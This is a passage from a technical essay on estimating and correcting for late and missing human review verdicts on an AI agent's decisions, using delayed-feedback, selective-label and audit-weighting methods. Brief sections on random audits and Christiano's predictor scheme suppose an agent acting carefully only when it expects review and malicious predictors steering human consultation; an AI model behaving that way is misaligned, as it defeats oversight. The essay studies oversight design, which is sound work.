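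Insurers face the same problem with accidents for which nobody has yet filed a claim. Public health agencies face it with infections that laboratories have not yet reported, which makes an epidemic seem to slow down in the most recent days. Both usually use older periods to find what share of reports arrives within a given time, then scale up the recent count accordingly. In the example, 39% of objections arrive within 30 days, so the operator would divide the 79 objections by 0.39 to get about 200. The method works only if at least one group of old cases is nearly complete and recent delays resemble the old ones.

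### How long to wait before training

An alternative to modelling the delay is to leave each case out of the training data until it reaches a certain age, called the waiting window. Under objections-only reporting, the panel's cases need about 180 days before the apparent rate comes within a percentage point of the true rate. A window that long would exclude the newest 1,800 reviewed cases, which is everything the panel was sent in the past six months.

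In advertising, long waits for labels have made predictions worse. The usual test data come from the advertising company Criteo, which released a log of about 16 million clicks over 60 days. About 23% of the clicks led to a conversion within 30 days. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction*, report that 42% of these conversions came within half an hour, 61% within a day and 81% within a week. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, found that waiting about 15 minutes worked best on these data, even though only 35% of conversions had arrived by then. Waiting longer than an hour made predictions significantly worse.

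Luo, Xv and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, compared waiting for complete labels with correcting early, incomplete ones, using data from the shopping platform Taobao. They measured how far each method closed the gap between a model that stops learning after its initial training and an *oracle*, an unattainable model that learns every eventual outcome immediately. A model that waited for complete labels and updated daily closed 42% of the gap in ranking accuracy. Every method that trained on early, incomplete labels closed at least 59%.

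The 15-minute wait in these results may not suit a review panel. Yang and colleagues could use a short wait because their method corrects each label when the conversion arrives. Advertising also changes by the hour, as campaigns start and shoppers become less active at night. How long a panel's operator should wait depends on how fast the cases and the panel's standards change, which may take months. Gaikwad proves that a moderate wait can beat using immediate labels when the total time for collecting data is fixed.

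An operator can also use several windows at once. *Online Conversion Rate Prediction via Multi-Interval Screening and Synthesizing under Delayed Feedback* (Liu, Ao and colleagues) trains one output of a neural network for each window, and a small second model to weight the outputs. The outputs with short windows respond to sudden changes, but their labels are less accurate than those from long windows.

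*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the delay into consecutive periods and predicts the chance of a conversion in each period, given that none came earlier. In the example, the chance of an objection is 7.9% in the first 30 days. If none has come by then, the chance is 8.3% between days 30 and 90, and if there is still none, it is 4.1% between days 90 and 180. The chance of an objection within 180 days is therefore 1 − 0.921 × 0.917 × 0.959, or 19%. Cases can train the first prediction once they are 30 days old, and only the last prediction needs cases that are 180 days old.

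Dividing the data this way leaves few labels for each period. After a year of reviews, only about 64 objections would be available to train the prediction for days 90 to 180. Tejera Vicente and colleagues compensate by training the same network to predict a more plentiful signal, such as how engaged a visitor was. The combined method only matched feedback-shift weighting, an older correction.

One of their rules could mislead an operator who copied it, because it adds a conversion to the training data as soon as it happens but adds a silent case only when the period ends. On a year of the panel's reviews, this would raise the estimated chance for days 30 to 90 from 8.3% to about 9.3%. Leaving out both kinds of case until the period ends is safer.

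### Weighting the labels

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) introduces feedback-shift weighting, which keeps the recent labels but changes how much each one counts. It is a form of importance weighting, which multiplies each training example's error by the ratio of how common its label should be to how common that label is in the data.

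At day 30 under objections-only reporting, objections are only 7.87% of labels but should be 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.2/0.0787 = 2.54. Silent cases are 92.13% of labels but should be 80%, so each gets a weight of 0.8/0.9213 = 0.87. For 1,000 cases, the weighted totals are 79 × 2.54 ≈ 200 objections and 921 × 0.87 ≈ 800 approvals, which match the correct shares. Under full reporting, the weights on finished cases are 2.54 for objections and 1/0.95 = 1.05 for approvals.

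This looks circular, because the formula contains the 20% that the operator is trying to find. Yasui and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the weights. The weight for an objection is 1 divided by the share of objections that arrive by that age. The weight for silence is the chance that a silent case will stay free of objections, which is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. An operator can estimate both from old cases:

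1. Pick a date in the past, say 180 days ago, and pretend that the data end there. The paper calls this a counterfactual deadline.
2. Take the cases that the panel had received by that date. The operator now knows what happened to nearly all of them.
3. Train one model to predict whether an eventual objection had arrived by the pretend date, given the features of the case and its age at the time. Train another to predict whether a case that was silent on that date stayed free of objections.
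4. Apply both models to today's cases and convert their predictions into weights.

On the Criteo data, this weighting gave a log loss of 0.3928, compared with 0.3989 for Chapelle's model and 0.4076 with no correction. Log loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better. The weighting took about 2 hours to train, compared with 140 hours for Chapelle's model. Yasui and colleagues set the deadline only seven days back, although conversions could take 30 days, so some of the "final" labels were wrong. The results were stable for deadlines between one and seven days.

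They also ran a live test for 14 days on about a million advertisements. The corrected model got 31% more conversions but spent 28% more money, and the cost per conversion did not change significantly. The uncorrected model had underestimated conversions and so bid too little. The equivalent in oversight would be a predictor that flags more decisions because it no longer mistakes slow objections for approvals. The test confirms that the bias matters in practice, but it is weak evidence about how accurately the model separates good cases from bad ones.

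### When a label changes after training

Advertising models usually learn from a continuous stream of clicks and don't go back over old data. If a model trains on a click labeled "no purchase" and the purchase comes later, there has to be a way to correct the error. Ktena and colleagues' *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) tested a method that immediately labels every new example negative. When a positive outcome arrives, the example enters the stream again with the right label, and the method weights examples to compensate for the false negatives.

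Later methods wait a little before assigning the first label. ES-DFM, by Yang and colleagues, then adds a second copy of each case that converts after the wait. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) object that these copies distort the data by over-representing the kinds of case that convert late. Their method, DEFER, eventually adds a second copy of every case, including those that never convert. DEFUSE, a label-correction method by Chen and colleagues, instead estimates how likely each case that has not yet converted is to convert later.

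Consider a case on which the panel stays silent for 30 days and then objects on day 50. With a 30-day wait and objections-only reporting, the methods would handle it like this:

| Method | Day 30, still silent | Day 50, objection arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-shift weighting | Enters as an approval with weight 0.87 | Nothing happens |
| ES-DFM | Enters as an approval with weight 0.97 | Enters again as an objection with weight 1.12 |
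| DEFER | Enters as an approval with weight 0.93 | Enters again as an objection with weight 1.44; cases that stay silent also enter again once their label is final |
| DEFUSE | Enters as 0.97 of an approval and 0.02 of an objection | Enters again as an objection with weight 1.00 |

The weights come from the formulas in each paper. Before weighting, objections make up 17.8% of the records in the ES-DFM stream (200 of the 1,121 records produced by 1,000 cases) and 13.9% in the DEFER stream. With the right weights, all four methods recover the true 20%. They behave differently when the weights are only estimates, and experiments are needed to determine how.

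Four studies have compared some of these methods on the Criteo data, and all of them report log loss:

| Method | Yang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.4047 | 0.4079 | 0.4055 | 0.3996 |
| Chapelle's likelihood | 1.2599 | – | – | 0.3970 |
| Feedback-shift weighting | 0.4099 | – | – | 0.3950 |
| ES-DFM | 0.3924 | 0.3956 | 0.3947 | 0.3939 |
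| DEFER | – | 0.3943 | 0.4800 | – |
| DEFUSE | – | – | 0.3946 | 0.3933 |
| TWICE | – | – | – | 0.3901 |
| Oracle | 0.3868 | 0.3891 | 0.3869 | 0.3890 |

A model that gave every click the average chance of converting would score about 0.54. Learning from the features therefore matters far more than correcting for delay, although the corrections close much of the remaining gap to the oracle. The numbers are not fully comparable across columns, because the studies trained their models differently and some uncorrected baselines include second copies of late conversions.

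In each of the four studies, the authors' own method performed best. Chapelle's likelihood did very badly in one and helped a little in another. Yang and colleagues attribute their result to the model's trouble converging on a stream, and it worked well when Yasui and colleagues trained it on a fixed dataset. DEFER beat ES-DFM in the study that introduced it, but its log loss was much worse in the next, possibly because the two studies treated silent clicks differently. Gu and colleagues got their best results by treating a silent click as final after three days, whereas Chen and colleagues waited the full 30 days and suspected that the old examples had skewed the data.

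ES-DFM is the best supported of these methods because it improved on the uncorrected baseline in all four. DEFUSE improved on ES-DFM by only 0.0001 in the study that introduced it, and the two methods' weights are also nearly the same in the panel example. Chen and colleagues warn that multiplying several estimated quantities can make training unstable when conversions are sparse.

### Longer delays

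Li and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou designed TWICE for conversions that may take a month to arrive. Like Chapelle's method, it keeps separate models for whether a conversion will happen and how long it will take, but it trains them on different data. Each click trains the conversion model once, after a short wait. Training fits the model's prediction for the full month, multiplied by the estimated share of conversions that arrive within the wait, to whether the click has converted by then. Later conversions train only the delay model. Predictions got worse when the team also used them to train the conversion model.

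Estimating delays from the objections that arrive today can give a biased answer, because those objections belong to cases from many different days, and the mix depends on how busy the agent was on each day. Suppose the panel's intake doubled 30 days ago. Recent cases would be overrepresented among today's objections, whose average delay would be about 47 days, although the panel still takes 60 on average. TWICE corrects for this by calculating how many conversions to expect from each earlier day's clicks and evaluating each arrival relative to those expected numbers.

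In the Criteo test, TWICE closed 90% of the log-loss gap between the uncorrected model and the oracle. Its advantage over the strongest competitor, the multi-window method of Liu and colleagues, was negligible for conversions within an hour and largest for those that took more than two weeks. TWICE also closed 90% of the gap on 174 million clicks from the company's own system, where only 0.64% converted within 30 days.

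The company then ran an eight-day live test on 10% of its traffic, and waited until every click was 30 days old before computing the results. Conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%. The model still underestimated conversions, but the ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. This ratio is the most relevant result for oversight, though it measures only average calibration, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

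TWICE assumes that its earlier predictions are right on average within each group of similar clicks, and that delays within a group don't change over time. Li and colleagues say both assumptions hold only approximately in practice. The groups also have to be large. If every click had its own group, there would be nothing to compare the arrivals with, and the delay model would learn nothing.

### Verdicts that are later overturned

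So far, we have assumed that an objection is final once it arrives. But many institutions allow appeals, so the operator wants to predict the judgment that stands after any appeal. Shops have a similar problem with refunds. Luo and colleagues predict whether a click will lead to a purchase that the buyer keeps, using records from Taobao that track each click through purchase and refund.

Late objections make the objection rate look too low, while late reversals make it look too high. Suppose appeals overturn a tenth of the panel's objections, an average of 60 days after the objection. Of 1,000 cases that are 30 days old, 79 have drawn an objection. Appeals will eventually overturn eight of these but have overturned only two so far.

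Luo and colleagues compared a model that predicts kept purchases directly with a two-stage model, which estimates the chance of a purchase and the chance of a refund after a purchase, then multiplies the first by 1 minus the second. The two models ranked clicks almost equally well, but the direct model predicted 24% more kept purchases than occurred, while the two-stage model predicted only 4% more. Their full method, TESLA, adds importance weights at each stage and also uses the length of the delay. It closed 81% of the gap in ranking accuracy between the initial model and the oracle, compared with 69% for DEFER, the strongest earlier method.

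This suggests storing the panel's original verdict and the result of any appeal as separate labels, each with its own date. If account holders or the agent's operator can also appeal approvals, reversed approvals need a third estimate, which refund data do not provide.

Some later verdicts add to earlier ones instead of reversing them. A panel might list one violation in its first report and add others as its investigation continues, so an early count is too low. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the total a shopper spends in the week after a click, which may include several purchases. Immediate purchases make up only 40% of that total. The method scales each partial total up to an estimate of the final one and trains the model on that estimate. When the week is over, a further step is meant to undo what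 the model learned from the partial total. The method improved accuracy by about 2%.

### Hundreds of verdicts instead of millions of clicks

The Criteo log contains 3.6 million conversions. The panel in the running example produces 730 objections a year, about 5,000 times fewer. Several assumptions behind the advertising methods fail at this scale, but others are unnecessary.

Estimated weights become unreliable first. After a year of reviews, the cases that are at least 180 days old include about 360 known objections, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 2.9 for the weight of an objection at day 30. If the operator estimates the weight separately for ten kinds of account, each kind has about 36 objections and the interval widens to 1.8–4.3. The problem is worse for the youngest cases because fewer than 5% of objections arrive within three days. An objection to a three-day-old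 case would get a weight of about 20, so one unusual case could noticeably change the model. Sharing the delay estimate across kinds of account reduces the noise, but it assumes that the panel takes equally long over all of them.

Delays in a review panel also affect one another, whereas one shopper's purchase rarely delays another's. Cases queue for the same few people, so if one panel member falls ill, dozens of verdicts may be late. The operator's 360 objections therefore provide less information about typical delays than 360 independent ones would, so even the ranges above are too narrow.

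Advertisers limit the delay by convention, and don't count a purchase made after 30 days as a conversion. A panel without a deadline has no such limit, so if it reports only objections, a silent case never becomes a confirmed approval. The operator could set a limit by predicting whether an objection will arrive within 180 days, but this would miss the slowest 5% of objections, which are perhaps also the most difficult.

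The techniques for streaming data, however, are mostly unnecessary here. ES-DFM and DEFER add second copies of cases because an advertising model cannot keep revisiting billions of clicks. An operator with 3,650 reviewed cases a year can retrain the predictor from scratch every week on the latest label for each case, so a changed verdict replaces the old one. Chapelle's likelihood suits this setting better than its streaming results suggest, because its slow training hardly matters with a few thousand cases. If the panel reports approvals, the likelihood needs the extra terms for them. The operator should also check how much the predictions change under different assumptions about the tail.

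Collecting better data may help more than improving the model. Gaikwad shows that if a learner can get some labels immediately, choosing those cases at random adds roughly one full example per label. If the panel fast-tracked one randomly chosen case a day, after a year the operator would have 365 prompt verdicts and could estimate the objection rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, without assuming anything about the delay. This works only if a fast-tracked case gets the same verdict it would have got in the normal queue. It should if fast-tracking only shortens the wait, but the verdict might change if the panel also skips part of its deliberation, as when the Oversight Board leaves out public comments to decide a case quickly.

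## Decisions that are never reviewed

The operator can check its prediction of a late verdict once the verdict arrives. But only ten of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions are sent to the panel, so the other 990 will never get a verdict. What the operator can learn about those 990 depends on how it chose the ten.

Banks have to deal with both late and missing labels. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that one real system blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraudulent purchase, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. These figures cover only frauds that somebody noticed. If neither the bank nor the cardholder ever notices a fraud, the bank's records continue to show the purchase as legitimate.

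### Three kinds of missing verdict

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values go missing. In *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain the categories using blood pressure readings absent from medical records. The same categories apply to missing verdicts.

Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if the chance of review is unrelated to anything about the case. The daily draw of ten cases in the running example meets this condition, so the panel's objection rate on those cases is an unbiased estimate of the rate on all 1,000.

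Verdicts are *missing at random* if the recorded features fully explain any difference between reviewed and unreviewed cases. Suppose the operator reviews a random 5% of accounts with over 100,000 followers and a random 0.5% of the rest. Large accounts will be overrepresented among the reviewed cases, so if the panel objects to them more often, the objection rate in the reviewed sample will be higher than the rate for all accounts. But the reviewed accounts are representative within each group, so the operator can correct the estimate by calculating a rate for each group and weighting it by that group's share of all accounts.

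Verdicts are *missing not at random* if reviewed and unreviewed cases would get different verdicts even when their recorded features are the same. For example, staff might refer an account to the panel after an unlogged phone call from someone the account holder has harassed. Among accounts with the same recorded features, the ones that reach the panel are then worse.

Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025), in *Missing data in ecology*, call the first two kinds ignorable, because an analyst who accounts for the recorded features need not model how the data went missing. The third kind is nonignorable. Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out that nobody can test from the dataset alone whether values are missing at random, since the test would require the missing values. Unlike most users of old medical records, an operator can check by sending some of the unreviewed cases to the panel.

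Dumelle and colleagues also treat values that nobody could have measured as a separate category. For example, if the panel approved a decision, there was no objection to appeal, so the operator should leave the appeal result blank rather than estimate it.

### When someone chooses where to look

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem of outcomes that can be observed only if someone makes a particular decision. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge releases the defendant. The judge may also have noticed something in the courtroom that was not recorded. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalises this by letting the decision depend on recorded features *X* and unrecorded features *U*, either of which may be related to the true label.

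Unrecorded reasons can do more than add noise. Suppose staff decide which of 1,000 restored accounts go to the panel. The panel would object to 60 of them because of their public posts and to another 50 because the account holder harassed people in private messages, which the case file leaves out. Harassers make up 5% of accounts whether their posts look harmless or suspicious. Their victims tend to phone, so staff refer 90% of the harassers. They also refer half of the other suspicious-looking accounts and about 1% of the other harmless-looking ones. The panel's objections would be distributed like this:

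| | All accounts | Referred to the panel | Not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts look harmless | 40 of 800 (5%) | 36 of 44 (82%) | 4 of 756 (0.5%) |
| Posts look suspicious | 70 of 200 (35%) | 39 of 104 (38%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |

A predictor trained on the referred cases would learn that harmless-looking posts are a warning sign. This is true of referred accounts, because when staff refer a harmless-looking account, it is almost always because of a phone call. Among accounts that nobody refers, the predictor would wrongly rank the harmless-looking ones as riskier than the rest.

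Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this kind of reversal in medicine. Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery with an invasive test, which few patients get. They decide whom to test using an electrocardiogram (ECG), along with symptoms and blood results that an ECG model doesn't have. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an ECG, while others can occur with a normal one.

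The team trained three models on the ECGs of tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients. For untested patients, the team checked the models' predictions against deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days, and the models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

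The two results concern different outcomes, and a major cardiac event is only a rough sign of missed disease. But such events were predictable from an ECG. Models trained on another hospital's data to recognise only the forms of disease that show on an ECG scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues calculated the exact risk among tested patients instead of training a model to estimate it, and the ranking of untested patients still became unreliable once testing was selective enough. They recommend predicting only what can be inferred from the model's inputs. In the account example, the panel could record whether each objection rested on the public posts or on outside information, and the operator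 could train a separate predictor for objections based on the posts.

Selective labels also make it hard to evaluate a model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused. D'Amour's article explains results by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how much uncertainty this creates. Suppose 3% of all applicants were refused by officers but would have been accepted by the model, and both kinds of error count equally. If all of these people would have repaid, they add 3 percentage points to the officers' error rate, and if all would have defaulted, they add 3 points to the model's. The difference between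 the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 6 points wide, however many old loans the company examines.

Differences between decision-makers can reduce this uncertainty. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that starts from the most lenient judge. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and another releases 70, and chance determines who gets which judge. The model ranks the first judge's 90 released defendants by risk and hypothetically detains the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known, so an evaluator can compare them with those of the 70 whom the second judge released. The method provides no information about defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) focuses on such cases, where experts all decide alike. A model trained on observed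 outcomes can only extrapolate to these cases, and it may be wrong. Having the model hand over cases when it is unsure doesn't solve this, because nobody can check the accuracy of its confidence without labels.

The problem gets worse if the model controls which labels it receives. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one kind of case and all the accepted cases have a positive label. Retraining on those cases pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no negative labels.

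### What fraud investigators check

Fraud detection works this way. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a payment system in which a model scores every authorised transaction and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards. In the team's experiments, investigators could check 100 cards a day. The data covered more than 75 million online transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Transactions on unchecked cards stay unlabelled until a customer disputes them or enough time passes without a dispute for the system to count them as genuine.

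The investigators' findings are recent, but they cover only cards that the model had scored as risky. Customers' labels cover all transactions but arrive later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each source and averaged their predictions. This put more fraudulent cards on the daily list of 100 than using a single model trained on both sources.

A model trained only on the investigators' findings was also good at filling the list, but it was by far the worst at ranking transactions in general. The second result is more relevant to oversight, because the agent acts on all 1,000 of its decisions and needs a sensible forecast for each, whereas investigators need a good list of 100 cards.

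### Weighting the reviewed cases

If the operator knows how likely each case was to be reviewed, it can correct for selection with *inverse-probability weighting*. Each reviewed case gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of review. A reviewed case that had a 10% chance, for example, gets a weight of 10 because it represents itself and nine similar cases that nobody reviewed.

Suppose the operator expands the panel and lets a model flag the 100 riskiest of the day's 1,000 decisions. The panel reviews all of these and objects to 50. It also reviews ten drawn at random from the other 900 and objects to one. All the verdicts have arrived, so there is no delay to correct for.

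| | Decisions | Reviewed | Objections | Weight per case | Estimated objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 51 | – | 140 |

The raw objection rate is 51 out of 110, or 46%, while the weighted rate is 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. The weighted estimate is right on average, but 90 of its 140 objections come from a single verdict. Its standard error is about 85 objections (900 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10)), and an exact 95% confidence interval for the number of missed objections runs from 2 to 400. If the true objection rate among unflagged cases were 10%, there would be a 35% chance that the ten audits found no objections, which would make the estimate of missed objections zero.

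The same weights apply in training, where each audited case counts 90 times as much as a flagged one. A predictor flexible enough to memorise its training data would learn a lot from the quirks of ten accounts.

Pooling the results over time helps. After 30 such days, the operator would have 300 audited cases, and the standard error of the average number of missed objections per day would fall to about 16. It could also divide the 110 daily reviews differently. If the panel would object to 50% of flagged and 10% of unflagged cases, the options compare as follows:

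| Reviews in one day | Objections found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged, 10 others | 51 | 85 |
| 50 flagged, 60 others, each drawn at random | 31 | 34 |
| 110 drawn at random from all 1,000 | 15 | 31 |

Reviewing only half of the flagged cases makes the estimate much more precise, but the panel misses about 20 objections it would otherwise have found. This is a serious drawback if an objection allows the operator to suspend a harmful account again.

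Weighting works only if the operator knows the chances of review or can estimate them from recorded features. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the true probabilities when the evaluators designed the selection themselves and estimates them otherwise. Estimation would not help with the staff referrals described above. Staff refer 44 of the 800 harmless-looking accounts, so each referred account would get a weight of about 18. The misleading rate of 82% would not change, because approvals and objections would get the same weight.

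When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied such weights to the investigators' findings, predictions got worse. They attribute this to the fact that transactions more likely to be fraudulent were also more likely to be checked, so weighting reduced the influence of the most likely frauds. The weights helped when the team replaced the investigators' findings with transactions drawn at random from those above €500, because selection then depended only on the recorded amount.

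### Adding a model's forecasts

*Doubly robust estimation* combines a model's forecasts for all cases with corrections from the reviewed ones. The estimated number of objections is the sum of the forecasts *m* for all cases, reviewed or not, plus the sum of *w*(*y* − *m*) over the reviewed cases, where *w* is the case's weight and *y* is 1 for an objection and 0 for an approval.

Suppose a model gives 60 of the 900 unflagged cases an 80% chance of objection and the other 840 a 5% chance, so it predicts 48 + 42 = 90 objections. One of the ten audited cases comes from the first group and draws the only objection. The model's forecasts for the ten add up to 0.8 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.25. Each audited case represents 90 unflagged cases, so the correction is 90 × (1 − 1.25) = −22.5, and the estimate becomes about 68 missed objections. If the model's forecasts are accurate, the standard error falls from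 85 to 67.

A bad model does little damage to the estimate. If it gives every unflagged case a 1% chance of an objection, it predicts nine objections, 0.1 of them among the audited cases. The audit found one, which is 0.9 more than predicted, so the correction is 90 × 0.9 = 81 and the estimate is again 9 + 81 = 90. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the forecasts are right. Under a random audit, the operator knows the weights, so poor forecasts can add noise but not bias, provided the model was not trained on the verdicts used to correct it.

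To train a predictor this way, the operator replaces *y* and *m* with the predictor's actual and estimated error on each case. *Debiasing the Conversion Rate Prediction Model* (2024) combines weighted and doubly robust training with Chapelle's likelihood for late purchases to handle both selection and delay. The combined method improved ranking accuracy over the best competing methods by 5.7% and 3.7% on two recommendation datasets. It assumes that, given the recorded features, whether somebody observes a case is unrelated to its outcome and its delay, so it would also fail on the harassment example.

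### Cases with no chance of review

Suppose 50 of the 900 unflagged accounts post in a language that nobody on the panel reads, so the operator leaves them out of the audit. Their chance of review is zero, so their weight, 1 divided by that chance, is undefined. A doubly robust estimate would use the model's forecasts for these accounts, with no verdicts to correct them. The panel might have objected to none of the 50 or to all of them, so the overall objection rate is uncertain by 5 percentage points even if the operator audits every other account.

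Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, which means that every kind of case has some chance of review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers only when labels are missing at random and overlap is strict. If the decision-maker saw unrecorded information, the paper derives a range instead. An operator can narrow the range by assuming that objections are about as common in the unreadable language as in others, but can't confirm this from the existing data. Paying for a translator and auditing even one of the 50 accounts each day would provide evidence, with 365 verdicts after a year.

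### What a random audit guarantees

Random audits satisfy all of these conditions by design. In the Arbital essay that compares counterfactual oversight with ordinary training, Christiano points out that the system makes its decision before chance determines whether that decision becomes a training case. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot treat audited cases differently from the rest. A predictor that does well on audited cases must therefore do well on unaudited ones, apart from sampling error. Christiano concludes that misleading correlations in the training data are unlikely to be a fundamental obstacle for a capable learner, since a correlation that holds among audited cases will also hold among the others.

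The sample of reviewed decisions has to be unpredictable as well as evenly spread. If the panel always reviewed the first ten decisions after midnight, an agent could learn to be careful only then. Christiano considers strict randomisation excessive for most current uses and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. He values the scheme mainly because it requires fairly few resources and should still work in extreme cases.

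Random audits need many reviews to find serious mistakes that are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a serious mistake, such as restoring an account that goes on to defraud thousands of people, and the agent makes about 37 of these a year. An audit of ten decisions a day would find one every 2.7 years on average, and a full year of audits would have a 69% chance of finding none. If those 3,650 reviews found none, the operator could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,200, which would still allow 300 a year. The audited cases would still be representative of the rest, but that doesn't help a predictor learn to recognise a kind of mistake that has never appeared in its training data.

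Reviewers may also resist spending time on extra checks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject the idea of asking fraud investigators to check transactions merely because the labels would be informative. They expect investigators to ignore such requests, because each one would take time away from a suspicious transaction. If investigators checked 100 random transactions a day, they would find about one fraud every five days.

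### Sending cases on which predictors disagree

Suppose the operator has two predictors that give opposite forecasts for 20 of the day's 1,000 decisions. On the other 980, both are right or both are wrong, so only the 20 disputed cases can show which predictor is more accurate. A daily audit of ten random decisions would include a disputed case about once every five days. Sending ten disputed cases to the panel every day would provide this evidence 50 times as fast.

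*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* applies the idea to a harder problem posed by Christiano. A system has several predictors of a human's answers. One is good, the others may be malicious, and nobody knows which one is good. Christiano suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking the human to answer them. But a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that does harm when the human considers it.

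The proposed scheme therefore takes questions only as they come up. When predictors with good records disagree, the system asks the human, uses the answer and updates every predictor's score. Otherwise, it uses the consensus. A malicious predictor can still wait for a suitable question and force the system to consult the human at a bad moment. The system could partly remedy this by trying to foresee disputed questions and asking them early, using a search too weak to find questions that a predictor has tailored to do harm.

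When the panel is slow, the agent has to act before its verdict arrives, and a bad predictor keeps its good record until then. Disagreement is also a poor guide to mistakes that all the predictors make. The scheme can trust a consensus because it assumes that one predictor is good. But two predictors trained on the same old verdicts may both miss a new type of scam and agree that the accounts are harmless. The panel would then never see those accounts, whereas a random audit would eventually include some.

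### Choosing cases while earlier verdicts are pending

Another common strategy is to review the cases a single predictor is least certain about. This works well if answers come at once, because each answer makes the predictor more certain about similar cases, and the strategy then selects other kinds. If answers are late, the predictor stays uncertain and the strategy keeps selecting the same kind of case. Suppose a new type of account appears, the predictor is uncertain about it, and the panel will object to every account of that type. With ten requests a day and an average delay of 60 days, the operator will have requested 160 reviews of this one type by the time the first 20 objections have arrived, on about day 16.

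Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, reduce this waste by filling in the pending labels. Their method finds the three most similar labelled cases and uses their majority label, weighted towards recent cases, until the real one arrives. The predictor then treats the region around a pending case as partly explored and requests labels for cases elsewhere. Across nine data streams, this consistently beat an earlier method of simulating the missing labels, even when the earlier method had the correct average delay. On three of the streams, labelling 25% of cases performed close to labelling them all.

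These results come from conditions far easier than a review panel's. The team labelled at least 5% of cases, compared with the panel's 1%. The average delay was at most a few hundred cases, whereas the panel's objections take 60 days on average, during which the agent makes 60,000 decisions. The filled-in labels are also guesses based on old verdicts, so a new type of account could get the label of a familiar type that looks similar, and the predictor would stop requesting verdicts on it too soon.

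Gomes and colleagues cite three conditions for active learning to succeed on changing data. The labelling budget must last indefinitely, the learner must be able to detect changes anywhere among the cases, and the labelled cases must preserve the distribution of incoming ones. Choosing only uncertain or disputed cases violates the last two conditions. An operator can meet them by reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases.

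For example, the panel could spend eight of its ten daily reviews on randomly drawn disputed cases and two on random cases from the other 980. Every decision would then have a known chance of review, so weighting would still work. Over a year, the panel would review 2,920 disputed cases, compared with about 73 under a purely random audit. The estimated objection rate for the undisputed cases would be less precise, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points after a year instead of 0.7.

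## Changes while verdicts are pending

Even a perfectly random audit covers only past cases, and the accounts, their owners' behaviour or the panel's rules may have changed by the time a verdict arrives. The corrections for late and missing verdicts all rely on old cases, so they work only as far as those cases resemble new ones.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the platform opens in a new country, and the agent starts to see accounts in a language that was rare before. The panel would still judge any given account the same way, but the mix of accounts has changed. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. What the predictor learned is still true, but it may not help much in predicting verdicts on the new accounts.

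Suppose a criminal group starts a large scam campaign with its usual methods. Good and bad accounts each look the same as before, but the share that would draw an objection rises from 20% to 40%. This is called *label shift*, or prior shift.

Finally, suppose the panel decides that an account with even one earlier warning should stay suspended. A case file that used to get an approval now gets an objection. This is *concept drift*, a change in the standard of judgment.

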